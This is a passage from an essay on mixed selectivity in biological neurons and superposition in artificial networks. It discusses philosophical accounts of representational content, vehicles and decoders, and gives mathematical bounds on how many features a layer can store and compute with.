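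Motion affected the population even when the monkey was supposed to ignore it. Strong irrelevant motion moved the activity further along the direction for motion than relevant motion of medium strength did, but had almost no effect on the monkey's choice. The directions for motion, colour and choice stayed nearly the same in both contexts. If they had changed, single neurons would have shown strong nonlinear interactions between context and the other variables, and the data gave little support for this. The result resembles the pair n1 and n2 on a larger scale, with variables that are mixed in each neuron but separable in the population. The analysis forced the four directions to be perpendicular, so the right angles between them are not evidence about interference.

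Mante and colleagues trained an artificial network on the task to explain how the same motion signal could affect the choice in one context and not in the other. In that network, an input pushes the activity away from a line of nearly stable states, and the connections between the neurons bring it back. The context determines whether it returns to a different point on the line, closer to one of the choices. This is only one possible mechanism. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) fitted two models to monkey recordings and found that they performed equally well. In one, the context changed the connections' effect, and in the other it subtly changed the inputs. Shea's circuit for judging colour or motion comes from Mante's experiment, which philosophers have also used to debate whether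 one pattern can have several contents.

### Specialised cells

Some neurons are highly specialised. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported recordings from electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, of eight people with epilepsy. Doctors had implanted the electrodes to locate the source of the patients' seizures. Of 993 recorded units (single neurons or small groups of neurons), 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of these responded to varied pictures of the same person, landmark, animal or object. One neuron fired for photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston. Another fired for photographs and a drawing of Halle Berry and for her written name, which shares no visual features with her face. Neuroscientists now call these neurons concept cells.

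Even concept cells may be polysemantic. The Aniston neuron also fired for Lisa Kudrow, who appeared with Jennifer Aniston in the series *Friends*. In 2008 the same group argued that no cell is likely to respond to only one thing. Researchers can test only around a hundred pictures in a session, while an adult recognises perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 things. If each cell responds to about half a per cent of them, it responds to between 50 and 150. When these things are connected, as the two actresses are, the cell may represent something broader, such as the series. This would fit the view that an apparently mixed neuron represents one property without an obvious name. But if many of the things are unrelated, the cell looks much more like unit 55.

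Animal studies have reached conflicting conclusions about whether neurons fall into distinct types. Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014), in *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*, recorded from the parietal cortex of rats making decisions based on sights and sounds. They tested whether the neurons fell into groups that each represented a particular variable, and found that selectivity for the different variables was distributed randomly across neurons. They concluded that the area works as a single network that other parts of the brain use in different ways depending on what the animal needs.

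Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables*, found that neurons in the rat orbitofrontal cortex fall into distinct groups, each matching one variable in a simple model of choice. The rats had to combine sensory evidence with the value of the rewards on offer, and the researchers clustered the neurons by their responses without assuming a model of the decision. One of the variables was decision confidence, which depends on both the strength of the evidence and the choice the rat makes. A regression on evidence and choice would therefore class a confidence neuron as mixed, although it follows a single variable. Whether a neuron counts as mixed thus depends on which variables the researchers put into the regression, and a neuron that seems to respond to a mixture may have a simple content when described with other variables.

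Neurons can be categorical without being pure, because all the neurons in a group could respond to the same mixture of variables. Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022), in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, distinguish mixed neurons that fall into groups from those that don't.

### How common is each kind?

The largest comparison so far is *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* by Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024), which Nature published in 2026 under a slightly different title. It used recordings of 13,733 neurons from 43 regions of the mouse cortex, all made during the same task, in which mice turned a wheel to move an image to the centre of a screen and received water for turning it the right way. Posani and colleagues described each neuron by its sensitivity to eight variables, including the side of the image, its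 contrast, the mouse's choice and the movement of its whiskers. They used a standard algorithm to sort the neurons into clusters and scored how well separated the clusters were.

Such an algorithm can find clusters in almost any data, so the researchers compared each score with the scores of artificial neurons drawn at random from a single cloud with the same average and spread. Only three of the areas with enough neurons to test were significantly more clustered than the artificial data: the primary visual area, the primary auditory area and one part of the primary touch area. Clustering became weaker from sensory areas towards those involved in cognition, while the dimensionality of the activity rose. When the researchers pooled all the areas that were not significantly clustered, clusters reappeared, because areas differ from one another even when the neurons within each one do not form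 groups. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, Stefano Fusi, who co-led the study, says that specialised neurons exist but are "the exceptions".

A linear readout could make more than 90 per cent of the possible divisions of the conditions in every area, including the three with clusters. Moderate specialisation therefore seems to reduce a population's flexibility only slightly, which makes the case for mixing a little weaker. The regression explained only 16 per cent of the variation in an average neuron's activity. Some of the rest is noise, but some may reflect variables the equation left out, and neurons that look unspecialised for these eight variables could be specialised for others.

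Other recent results are more mixed:

- In two visual areas of the macaque brain, *Differential clustering of visual and choice- and saccade-related activity* found that about half the neurons carried both visual and eye-movement signals (49 per cent of 493 neurons in one area and 54 per cent of 292 in the other). About 30 per cent carried only visual signals, and 8 or 9 per cent only eye-movement signals.
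- *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* found neurons in the monkey prefrontal cortex that responded only to number or only to the decision, alongside neurons that responded to combinations.
- *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* found that neurons in the medial prefrontal and parietal cortex were not randomly mixed. It described each neuron by its responses over time as well as across types of trial, which may reveal groups that other descriptions miss.
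- In 2026, *Heterogeneous Medial Prefrontal Cortex Ensembles Exhibit Reproducible Internal Temporal Dynamics* sorted 240 mouse neurons into four clusters that were better separated than a random model predicts. But the times at which the neurons responded most strongly were spread across the whole trial, so the researchers treated the clusters as a convenient summary and not as real types.

Recording methods may explain some of the disagreement. Liam Paninski, who co-led the mouse study with Fusi, said in The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* that lowering a single electrode into the brain can miss quieter neurons, which respond to a range of things. The task probably matters too, since weighing rewards against evidence may need variables that turning a wheel does not. The evidence so far favours widespread mixing beyond the first sensory areas, with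 some specialised neurons in those areas.

### What carries over to unit 55

Superposition doesn't explain the mixed selectivity in these experiments well. Networks use superposition when they have more features to represent than dimensions, but Mante and colleagues had 1,402 recordings for four variables, and Posani and colleagues had thousands of neurons for eight. Animals outside the laboratory deal with far more than eight variables, so brain areas may also use superposition, but these experiments can't show whether they do.

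Nonlinear mixing and superposition are also useful in opposite circumstances. The term cxy matters only when *x* and *y* are both present, so the brain benefits from the mixture if the two variables often occur together, as a cue and a context do. Superposition works best when features seldom occur together. Few photographs show both a cat and a car, so InceptionV1 would gain little from a neuron that signals the combination. Every brain area needs some nonlinear mixtures, but that is no reason to think a mixture of cats and cars is useful.

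Some artificial neurons resemble the useful ones in the brain. For example, the earlier neuron that helps to multiply two numbers computes (x + y)². When x and y are each 0 or 1, its output equals x + y + 2xy, which is a nonlinear mixture.

Mixing in the brain may also be a by-product. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* simulated networks of 1,000 neurons with random connections, and 99.9 per cent of the neurons showed nonlinear mixed selectivity. In such a model only the readout learns, so learning didn't create the individual mixtures. The neurobiologist Anne Churchland, a co-author of the rat parietal study, told The Transmitter that a less structured brain is easier to build because its connections don't need precise targets. If a neuron's mixture comes from random wiring, a theory that bases content on selection gives no reason to treat that mixture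 as the neuron's content. The readouts may still have been selected for using it, which would support assigning the content to the population. Incidental polysemanticity differs because training strengthens each of the artificial neuron's responses.

The finding that populations can be readable when single neurons are not does carry over, so we should be cautious about treating unit 55 as the vehicle just because it is easy to measure. But, as with n1, the finding doesn't prove that the unit has no content of its own.

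Neurons may also change what they respond to within a fraction of a second. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, found that face-selective neurons in macaques at first responded in a way suited to detecting a face, then switched together to a code suited to telling faces apart. This is the best precedent in the brain for the view that a neuron can have one content on one occasion and another on the next. InceptionV1 can't do quite the same because it processes each photograph in a single pass. Anything that settled whether its unit 55 stood for a cat or a car on a given occasion would have to come from the other neurons active at the same time.

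## Can one pattern of activity carry several contents at once?

Mante and colleagues could read both the motion and the colour of the dots from the activity of the same prefrontal neurons at the same moment. Many neuroscientists would say this activity represents both. Hacohen and Vishne call this content multiplicity, and argue that a brain state can't have several contents independently of researchers' interests. Their argument is about the representations neuroscientists describe, but it seems to apply equally to a layer of an artificial network, whose activation vector has to carry everything that later layers will use.

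### The exclusivity argument

The argument has five steps:

1. Neuroscientists regularly treat the same neural state as a representation of several different things.
2. To represent X is to represent only X.
3. So a state can represent both X and Y only if it represents X relative to one factor and Y relative to another.
4. Both factors may be natural, but no natural fact selects one of them and leaves out the other.
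5. Researchers can select one by focusing on it, so their focus helps to determine what the state represents.

The evidence for multiplicity comes from neural populations like the one in Mante's experiment, which can track several features at once along different directions. To explain exclusivity, Hacohen and Vishne compare representation with marriage and friendship. Alice can be friends with both Bob and Carol, but in most countries she can't be legally married to both. They think representation is like marriage because, if a neuron represents red, firing for anything that isn't red is an error. Giving the neuron this content therefore also determines its relation to everything else.

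Disjunctive contents such as "red or moving left" and conjunctive ones such as "red and moving left" are exclusive too. Exclusivity is therefore no reason to prefer "cat" to "cat or car" as the content of unit 55. It only implies that the unit can't have both of these contents without some further qualification.

The qualification is that Alice could be married to Bob under the law of country A and to Carol under the law of country B. If the two countries united and still allowed only one spouse, she would be married to neither. Hacohen and Vishne conclude that each marriage exists only relative to one country considered on its own. Similarly, the drawing that can look like a rabbit or a duck represents a rabbit relative to one observer at one moment, and a duck relative to another observer or moment.

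A theory that bases content on function could supply such factors if evolution gave one state two functions, so that the state represents X relative to one and Y relative to the other. Hacohen and Vishne accept that both functions could be natural and objective. But the animal has both at once, and they think that the content X requires considering the first function alone. In their words, "Mother Nature doesn't really do localizations". Appealing to each function's own history of selection doesn't help, since there are then two histories to choose between.

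On this account, the researcher only chooses among factors that exist anyway. But that choice is enough to show that the state lacks "original" content, meaning content independent of anyone's interests. Hacohen and Vishne extend this conclusion to all neural representations, including those with a single content, because they want one notion of representation for the whole of neuroscience. They leave open whether thoughts have original content.

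### Does exclusivity require someone to choose?

The argument may rely on two senses of "represent". *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several relations that neuroscientists study under that name. A neural response may be sensitive to a feature, specific to it or invariant to other features, and it also has downstream effects. Sensitivity isn't exclusive, so it isn't puzzling that the same activity is sensitive to both motion and colour. If neuroscientists mean only this when they say a population represents two things, they don't mean the exclusive relation that the rest of the argument is about. Hacohen and Vishne themselves cite a study by Favela and Machery which suggests that neuroscientists don't necessarily think of representation as being about something in the philosopher's sense.

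The point about error also doesn't show that a state has only one content. Responding to anything other than red is a mistake relative to the content "red", but a state with this content may have others. If a state represents both "red" and "moving left", then its response to a green object moving left is wrong about the colour and right about the motion. This is a contradiction only if the state as a whole must be either right or wrong. Hacohen and Vishne seem to allow each content to be assessed separately, since they want the directions for different features to be perpendicular so that a population can misrepresent one feature while correctly representing another.

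The marriage comparison suggests a better answer for the naturalist than Hacohen and Vishne allow. Alice is married to Bob under the law of country A no matter which country anyone is considering. In the same way, a state could represent X relative to one function and Y relative to another, with both facts holding at once. A researcher's focus would then determine which of these facts a sentence reports, but not whether it is a fact. Uniting the countries replaces their two laws with one, but two functions in the same animal remain separate.

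This answer makes content a relation between a vehicle, a condition in the world and a use, so the question "What does this state represent?" has no complete answer until someone names the use. Anyone who wanted content without that qualification will feel that Hacohen and Vishne's argument succeeds. But having to name the use doesn't make content depend on researchers.

### One signal with two uses

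Shea gives an example within a single animal, the roundworm *C. elegans*, which makes a balancing movement when it senses pressure at its front. This reflex would get in the way when the worm pushes itself forward, so the signal that drives the worm forward also cancels the reflex. For the motor system, the signal is an instruction to move. For the balancing mechanism, it is a report that the worm is moving. If an obstacle stopped the worm, the report would be false but the instruction would only be unfulfilled. It is hard to see how a single content could capture both, and the signal has both uses regardless of which one an observer focuses on.

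Shea adds that some animals may have two signals, one for each job, and that one representation rarely feeds two entirely separate systems. The worm is therefore better evidence that one vehicle can have two contents than that this is common. Also, not every use creates a content of the same standing. A firefly's flash signals to other fireflies that a receptive female is near, and predators use it to find a nutritious insect, but only the first use is part of a cooperative signalling system.

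### Is it really the same vehicle?

The prefrontal recordings differ from the worm's signal because motion and colour correspond to different directions in activation space. One could therefore count each direction as its own vehicle, with position along one representing motion and position along the other representing colour. No single vehicle would then carry both contents. Hacohen and Vishne treat the whole population as the vehicle because each direction involves many neurons. But two vehicles can share all their parts, just as the row totals and column totals of a table are different quantities even though they come from the same cells.

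Shea describes a single vehicle that varies along two dimensions, each of which has a complete content by itself. The honeybee's dance, for example, indicates both the direction of nectar and its distance. If other bees couldn't make out the part of the dance that indicates distance, the dance would still represent a direction.

We can explain the bees' behaviour more easily if the direction and the distance are separate contents of the dance. Suppose the dance indicates nectar to the north, 500 metres away, but the nectar is 800 metres away in that direction. Bees that follow the dance will still set off in the right direction. A single conjunctive content, "nectar to the north, 500 metres away", might seem simpler and would also satisfy exclusivity, but it would be false here, just as it would be if the dance were wrong about everything.

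Another possibility is that the monkeys' prefrontal activity has one content at a time, representing motion when the task is to judge motion and colour when the task is to judge colour. Shea rejects this because the same activity also carries the irrelevant information, which is used when the task changes. The monkeys' behaviour supports Shea, because the feature they were supposed to ignore still slightly influenced their choices.

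### Burnston's case against separate parts

Burnston (2020), in *Contents, vehicles, and complex data analysis in neuroscience*, objects to a broader assumption in Shea's account, which Burnston calls algorithmic homuncularism. On this assumption, each step of the algorithm that explains a behaviour has its content in a distinct physical part of the brain, and causal relations between those parts carry out the steps in order.

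Burnston's first example is the orbitofrontal cortex, a region involved in choosing between rewards. Some of its cells fire in proportion to the value of the option the animal chooses. In a step-by-step model, these cells receive the values of the options from other cells and compute the value of the choice. Hunt and colleagues (2015) tested this idea on monkeys choosing between options with different benefits and drawbacks. They summarised the population's electrical activity with a few components that captured most of its variation. One component mainly reflected how quickly the activity rose during a trial. Once they took it into account, the value of the chosen option did not help explain any more of the cells' firing. The apparent signal for chosen value seems to have come from activity rising faster when the stakes were higher.

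Rich and Wallis (2016) taught monkeys the reward values of four pictures and then let them choose between two at a time. Using a decoder, they found that the neural population alternated between representing the values of the two pictures. It switched more often when the values were close, and the monkeys took longer to decide when there were more switches. This looks like deliberation by the whole population, with no separate comparison stage. It is also a good example of the same neurons having different contents at different moments, but not of one pattern having two contents, because the pattern changes with each switch.

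Burnston makes a similar criticism of how Shea describes Mante's experiment. Shea posits one vehicle for the context (which judgement the monkey had to make), another that varies with motion and colour, and a later step that produces the choice. Burnston asks why we shouldn't count motion and colour as two vehicles, or treat context, motion and colour as three dimensions of one. Single neurons mix these variables, so we can't distinguish the vehicles by assigning each its own group of neurons. We can't separate them into stages in time either, because the population has some position along every direction at every moment.

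The argument about time is weaker than the one about neurons. A population can have a position along the choice direction without representing a choice. In the published analysis, the population's activity starts from the same point on every kind of trial and diverges only after the dots appear. We could say that the population starts to represent a choice when its position along that direction begins to depend on the evidence. This happens gradually, so there is no sharp boundary between stages, but some contents still come before others. The overlap between motion and colour isn't an objection to Shea, who already assigns both to one distributed vehicle.

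On Burnston's alternative proposal, a system has distinct vehicles for several contents if variation in each has a distinct effect on the system's dynamics, and those effects help the system perform its task. The vehicles can then overlap completely in space, but Burnston still treats them as real because the physical connections produced by learning give motion and colour their different effects.

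This is an attractive account of overlapping vehicles, but it can't settle how many contents a pattern has, because we have to list the candidate contents before we can test whether each has its own effect. If we list "cat" and "car" for unit 55's layer, we may find two vehicles, but if we list only "cat or car", we may find one.

### Which patterns are the vehicles?

Shea and Burnston both assume that there are facts about which patterns are vehicles. Mace, in *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, doubts that neuroscientists have established any. The usual evidence that a pattern is real is that researchers find it again at other times, in other brains and with other instruments. But to say that they have found the same pattern, they need to know which similarities matter. In a sequence of electrical pulses, for example, the vehicle might be the exact timing of each pulse, the overall shape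 of the sequence or just the average pulse rate.

Neuroscientists ignore some of the detail in their recordings, for example by averaging or smoothing them. Mace thinks this is good scientific practice but poor evidence that the brain uses the resulting patterns, because the missing detail may be what matters.

Mace, in *On Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, distinguishes two forms of the problem. In one, a vehicle's boundaries are unclear, so we don't know whether adding a few neurons to a group gives a better estimate of the same vehicle or picks out a different one. In the other, there are rival candidates for the vehicle. Researchers have proposed that memories reside in molecules, in the connections between neurons or in groups of neurons, and an experiment that alters one of these usually alters the others. Mace describes both forms as limits on our knowledge, so they don't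 show that there is no fact about the vehicle. Mace still takes them as a reason to be a pragmatist about vehicles.

Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, make a related objection to Frances Egan, who is a realist about vehicles and a pragmatist about contents. They argue that researchers find vehicles by looking for activity that correlates with a suspected content, so they can't identify the vehicles first and assign contents later. In the *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan accepts that the search has to start this way but denies that the suspected content is therefore essential to the vehicle. That seems right as a general point, since a feature we use to find something, such as a suspect's hat, need not be essential to it.

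An artificial network removes some of these difficulties. Researchers can record every activation exactly and change one while holding the others fixed. The question of what to count as the same vehicle remains, and Mace draws on four conditions that Shea proposed in 2007 for connectionist networks. A type of vehicle should:

- capture something about how the network performs its task;
- ignore the details of particular weights and activations;
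- be such that different networks trained on the same task can share it;
- help to explain why the network succeeds on new examples.

Unit 55 does badly on these conditions. It is a neuron in one trained network, and nobody expects a second network trained on the same photographs to combine cat faces with car fronts in its own unit 55. A direction for cats does better, because another network could also have a direction for cats, even if different neurons made it up.

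### What follows for a superposed vector

Suppose that a layer of two neurons represents three features, with the feature directions (1, 0) for cats, (0, 1) for lamps and (0.6, 0.8) for cars. If a photograph shows one of these things, the layer's activation vector is the corresponding direction, and reading along all three gives these values:

| Photograph | Cat reading | Lamp reading | Car reading |
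|---|---|---|---|
| cat only | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| lamp only | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| car only | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

Shea's model of one vehicle with several dimensions doesn't fit this layer well. A bee can vary direction and distance independently, but here the car reading is always 0.6 times the cat reading plus 0.8 times the lamp reading. The car reading can still be useful if the network treats only high readings as significant and photographs seldom show two of these things together. On Shea's theory, "car" would then be a third content if the reading's correlation with cars explained some of the network's success.

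Hacohen and Vishne's model fits even less well, because the directions are not perpendicular. Suppose a later neuron treats any cat reading above 0.5 as a sign of a cat. When the photograph shows only a car, the activity that correctly represents the car also wrongly represents a cat. A researcher could focus on either direction, but the two judgments of accuracy would no longer be independent.

On Burnston's proposal, each direction is a distinct vehicle to the extent that it has its own effect on later layers. In this example the effects overlap, because moving the vector along the car direction raises the other two readings as well as the car reading. Whether there are three vehicles may therefore be a matter of degree, and depends on how well the later layers suppress the unwanted effects.

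The answer to Mace's question about boundaries determines whether the photograph of the car produces an error. It does if the vehicle for "cat" is a cat reading above 0.5, but not if the vehicle is a reading above 0.9. It might be very hard to find out which is right in a brain, but in an artificial network we can look at the weights and the constant that each later neuron adds to its sum, which together set its cutoff. Two later neurons might read the same direction with different cutoffs, so the same activation would be a false report of a cat for one and no report for the other. That difference would come from the network's own connections, not from a researcher's choice of which neuron to study.

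## When features share dimensions, what fixes which ones are present?

Whether the car photograph's cat reading of 0.6 was an error depended on the cutoff of the neuron that read it. More generally, in the mathematics of superposition, the features one can recover from an activation vector depend on the decoder, the procedure used to recover them.

### Adding up feature directions

The standard model starts from a list, f, of the value of every feature on an input, such as 1 for "contains a cat" and 0 for "contains a lamp". The directions of the features form the columns of a table of numbers, W. The activation vector is

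h = Wf = f1w1 + f2w2 + … + fmwm,

so the layer adds up the feature directions, each in proportion to its feature's value. Reading h along w1 gives

f1(w1·w1) + f2(w2·w1) + … + fm(wm·w1),

where the dot means multiplying two directions entry by entry and adding the results. The first term is the signal and the rest is interference. Absent features have the value zero and contribute nothing, so interference stays small if features are sparse, meaning that each is zero on most inputs. The model takes the list f as given, whereas researchers who study a trained network have to estimate it.

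### Two features in one dimension

Suppose a layer has one unit, without a ReLU, and has to store two features. Let f1 be 1 if a photograph shows a cat and f2 be 1 if it shows a car. Each appears in 5 per cent of photographs, independently of the other. If cats have the direction 1 and cars the direction −1, the unit's activation is h = f1 − f2. Two ReLU neurons in the next layer can read the features back, one from the positive part of h and the other from the negative part.

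| Photograph | Probability | h | Cat reading | Car reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.9025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cat only | 0.0475 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| car only | 0.0475 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| both | 0.0025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are wrong only when the photograph shows both, which happens once in 400 photographs. Shi and colleagues measure recovery by the share of a feature's variance that the decoder accounts for. Here the mean squared error for each feature is 0.0025 and the variance is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, so the decoder accounts for about 95 per cent of each feature's variance. If each feature is present with probability p, the share is 1 − p/(1 − p), which approaches 100 per cent as the features become rarer.

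A linear decoder, which can only multiply h by a number and add a constant, does much worse. If it estimates f1 by multiplying h by w, it misses part of f1, which adds an error proportional to (1 − w)², and wrongly includes part of f2, which adds an error proportional to w². The total error is smallest at w = ½, where half of the variance remains unexplained, however rare the features are. This decoder estimates f1 as 0.55 for a photograph of a cat alone and as −0.45 for a photograph of a car alone.

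Some of this disadvantage comes from how we measure it. If we apply a cutoff of 0.3 to the linear estimate, we detect cats exactly as well as the ReLU neuron does. The ReLU improves the estimate of the feature's value but doesn't help decide whether the feature is present.

### What does zero represent?

When h is 0, the photograph shows either both things or neither. No decoder can tell these cases apart, because the subtraction gives 0 in both. The linear decoder's failure was less serious, because h still contained the information and a better decoder could have used it.

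This is the disjunction problem again. If h = 0 represents "neither", it is wrong in about one of every 362 occurrences, but it is never wrong if it represents "neither or both". It is also never wrong if h represents a single quantity, "cats minus cars", with the values −1, 0 and 1. On that description nothing is in superposition, because there is one feature in one dimension. Elhage and colleagues remark that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be, and the same is true of superposition.

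Shea's theory favours reading h = 0 as "neither", provided that later layers use h to find cats and cars. When h = 0, those layers usually succeed because the photograph contains neither, and they fail whenever it contains both. Training also tends to produce this code only where "neither" is a good guess. Storing one feature and treating the other as always absent gives a total squared error of p, which is 0.05 here, while sharing the dimension gives 2p², or 0.005. Sharing stops being better at p = ½, where h = 0 is equally likely to come from both things or neither.

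With more features, an assumption about how many can be active together can likewise settle which ones are present. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, store three colours in two dimensions, with red, green and blue pointing to the corners of a triangle centred on zero. Dark red (⅓, 0, 0) and salmon (1, ⅔, ⅔) then have the same vector, (⅓, 0). If at most two of the colours can be active, the vector must stand for dark red. But nothing in the vector enforces this rule. Whether it holds depends on which colours the system encounters, so the vector's content depends partly on the outside world.

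### Networks whose features researchers chose

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues avoided the question of which features are real by choosing the features themselves. Each input was a list f of feature values, and each value was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A small network was trained to compress f into h = Wf and then rebuild it by taking the dot product of h with each feature's direction (its column of W), adding a constant and applying a ReLU. The loss weighted errors on some features more heavily than errors on others.

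With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on sparsity. When the features were never zero, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and did not store the other three. When each was zero 80 per cent of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposites, like the cat and car above. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network never stored more features than it had dimensions.

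Elhage and colleagues explained this as a balance between the benefit of storing another feature and the harm from interference. When only one feature is active, the ReLU turns negative interference into zero, so features can point in opposite directions without causing error. A negative constant can also remove small positive interference, though it slightly shrinks the true signals. Other researchers have since found, as Shi and colleagues report, that the arrangement changes with the training objective and correlations between features, so we shouldn't expect pentagons wherever there is superposition.

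In these networks, the training target determines which features count. The output has one unit for each feature, and training adjusts each unit to reconstruct its feature. InceptionV1's target is a label for the whole photograph, so it doesn't determine which features the layer containing unit 55 should store.

### One vector, four decoders

The layer for cats, lamps and cars shows how much can depend on the decoder. Its feature directions were (1, 0) for cats, (0, 1) for lamps and (0.6, 0.8) for cars, but later neurons don't have to read along these directions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes a feature's representation vector, which the layer adds when the feature is present, from its probe vector, which reads the feature out. A probe for cats should be perpendicular to the representation vectors of other features. It can also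 be nearly perpendicular to the cat's own representation vector, but only if the vectors are long.

Suppose the next layer has these three neurons, where h1 and h2 are the two entries of h:

- cat: ReLU(h1 − 0.75h2)
- lamp: ReLU(h2 − 1.33h1), with 1.33 standing for 4/3
- car: ReLU(2.5h1 + 2.5h2 − 2.5)

When a photograph shows a single thing, these neurons produce exactly the right readings. For example, a car now gives a cat reading of 0 instead of 0.6. But a photograph of a cat beside a lamp has the vector (1, 1), and different decoders recover different features from it.

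| Decoder | Cat | Lamp | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read along each feature's own direction | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| The three neurons above | 0.25 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Find the values with the smallest total that produce h | 0.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Find the combination of zeros and ones that produces h | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only the last decoder is right. It works because each of the eight possible combinations of three all-or-nothing features has a different vector. If features can take any value, the vector is ambiguous, since a cat and a lamp at full strength add up to the same vector, (1, 1), as a strong car and a faint cat. The last decoder also quickly becomes impractical as features are added, since 100 features have about 10³⁰ combinations.

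### How many features fit?

The third decoder in the table is a standard method from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse lists from a few measurements. It fails here because two dimensions are too few, but mathematicians have known since the 2000s that it works in wider layers. Garg and colleagues compared how many dimensions a layer needs for this method and for linear decoding when at most k of m possible features are active at a time.

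| Decoder | Inputs it must handle | Dimensions, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest total | every combination of k features | k log(m/k) is enough |
| One linear reading per feature | every combination of k features | k² log m is enough, and (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary |
| One linear reading per feature | typical combinations of k features | k log m is enough |

The first half of the second row has a short proof. If k features are active, each adds some interference to a given reading, so the total error stays below ε if every overlap is below ε/k. Random directions have overlaps below μ in about (log m)/μ² dimensions, and setting μ = ε/k gives k²(log m)/ε² dimensions.

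Garg and colleagues prove that no other arrangement does much better. If there are too few dimensions, every large enough group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. A theorem about graphs then implies that some feature has at least 2k others interfering with it this strongly. At least k of these shift its reading in the same direction, so when all k are active the reading is off by more than ε.

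They also show that adding a constant and a ReLU to the linear reading doesn't remove this limit. A ReLU neuron fires when its weighted sum passes a cutoff, so if it can tell whether a feature is present, a linear reading with a cutoff can too. For a fixed k, though, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions even with linear reading.

The third row comes from Vompa (2026), *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, which requires only that the decoder succeed with high probability on any one combination. With 10,000 features, 10 of them active, and an allowed error of up to one half, Vompa's formula without noise gives about 1,160 dimensions as enough to read all the features with a probability of 99 per cent. The random construction that covers every combination would need about 18,400, more than one dimension per feature.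 Ivanitskiy and colleagues found a similar gap. In a layer of d dimensions, their decoder can handle on the order of d/log m active features if the features are random, but only about √d if it must handle the worst case.

So how many features a layer holds also depends on which inputs count. The feature combinations that cause errors may never occur, but some unusual combinations matter. Vompa mentions that "Christmas" and "December" can have similar directions, so that each helps in recovering the other, but a network may also need to represent "Christmas in July".

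### Storing features and computing with them

A layer can store two features without enabling the next layer to combine them. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two standards for storing a feature. The weak standard, linear separability, requires that some weighted sum of the layer's activations is always higher when the feature is present than when it is absent. The strong standard requires that some weighted sum is always close to the feature's value. If "cat" and "car" both meet the strong standard, a later neuron can approximately detect "cat and car" by computing ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), where x1 and x2 are the two weighted sums. If they meet only the weak standard, the gap between present and absent may be tiny, and Hänni and colleagues prove that there can then be no weighted sum of the next layer's neurons that separates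 "both" from everything else.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, measured how many dimensions a layer needs for its features to be combined, when the features have random directions and k out of k⁴ are active. For large k, recovering each feature with its own reading and a shared cutoff takes about 18k log k dimensions. Computing "both present" for every pair in a single step takes about 50k log k, because a neuron that adds two readings has to distinguish a total of 2 from a total of 1 while interference distorts both readings. A layer with 30k log k dimensions would therefore hold "cat" and "car" for a decoder that first recovers the features and then combines them, but would not reliably give every pair to a decoder that works in one step, so the number of layers in the decoder matters as well as its type.

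Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, found a much larger gap between storage and computation by counting weights. The number of features a layer can store can grow exponentially with its number of neurons, n, but the layer can compute at most about n²/log n features, because its roughly n² weights have to specify which features to compute. This limit applies to a design that must be able to perform any task in a large family by changing its weights. A network for one fixed task can be smaller. Hänni and colleagues showed that about √m neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors, can compute all pairwise conjunctions of m sparse features.

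Whether training finds such solutions is less clear. Shi and colleagues describe a dispute that began when Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network whose 50 neurons seemed to compute 100 functions. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) found that the apparent gain came from a linear term hidden in the task and disappeared when they removed it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then penalised large errors more heavily and obtained a network that did share its neurons, with each feature using 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron serving 10 to 12 features. When they moved one feature's pattern of activity onto another feature's neurons, the network's strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested. This is good evidence that the vehicle for each feature in this network is a small pattern of activity rather than a single neuron.

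### Do the network's own layers pick out the decoder?

Which features a vector contains depends on which decoders we allow, so we need a reason to prefer one class of decoder. Allowing any decoder attributes far too many features to a layer. For example, some complicated function of a photograph's pixels can compute whether it shows a cat, so the pixels would already contain the cat feature before the network processes them. If we allow only linear decoders and require them to explain more than half of each feature's variance, the single unit h = f1 − f2 contains neither the cat feature nor the car feature, although two neurons in the next layer can use both.

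The natural compromise is to count only the decoders in the network itself, its later layers, since no researcher has to choose them. This standard is stricter than counting everything that could be read. Garg and colleagues point out that a next layer of 1,000 neurons makes only 1,000 linear readings, however many features are available. Hänni and colleagues show that a wide enough layer with random weights already makes every pairwise conjunction of its sparse inputs readable. So later neurons might not use a readable feature such as "cat and car", or "red" in Thorpe's code.

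In another way the compromise is more permissive than a linear test, because several layers together can do decoding that no single layer could. Vompa cites a proof that transformers, the networks behind most language models, can implement a step-by-step version of sparse decoding, and concludes that they could store features that linear methods miss. The proof does not show that trained models decode this way.

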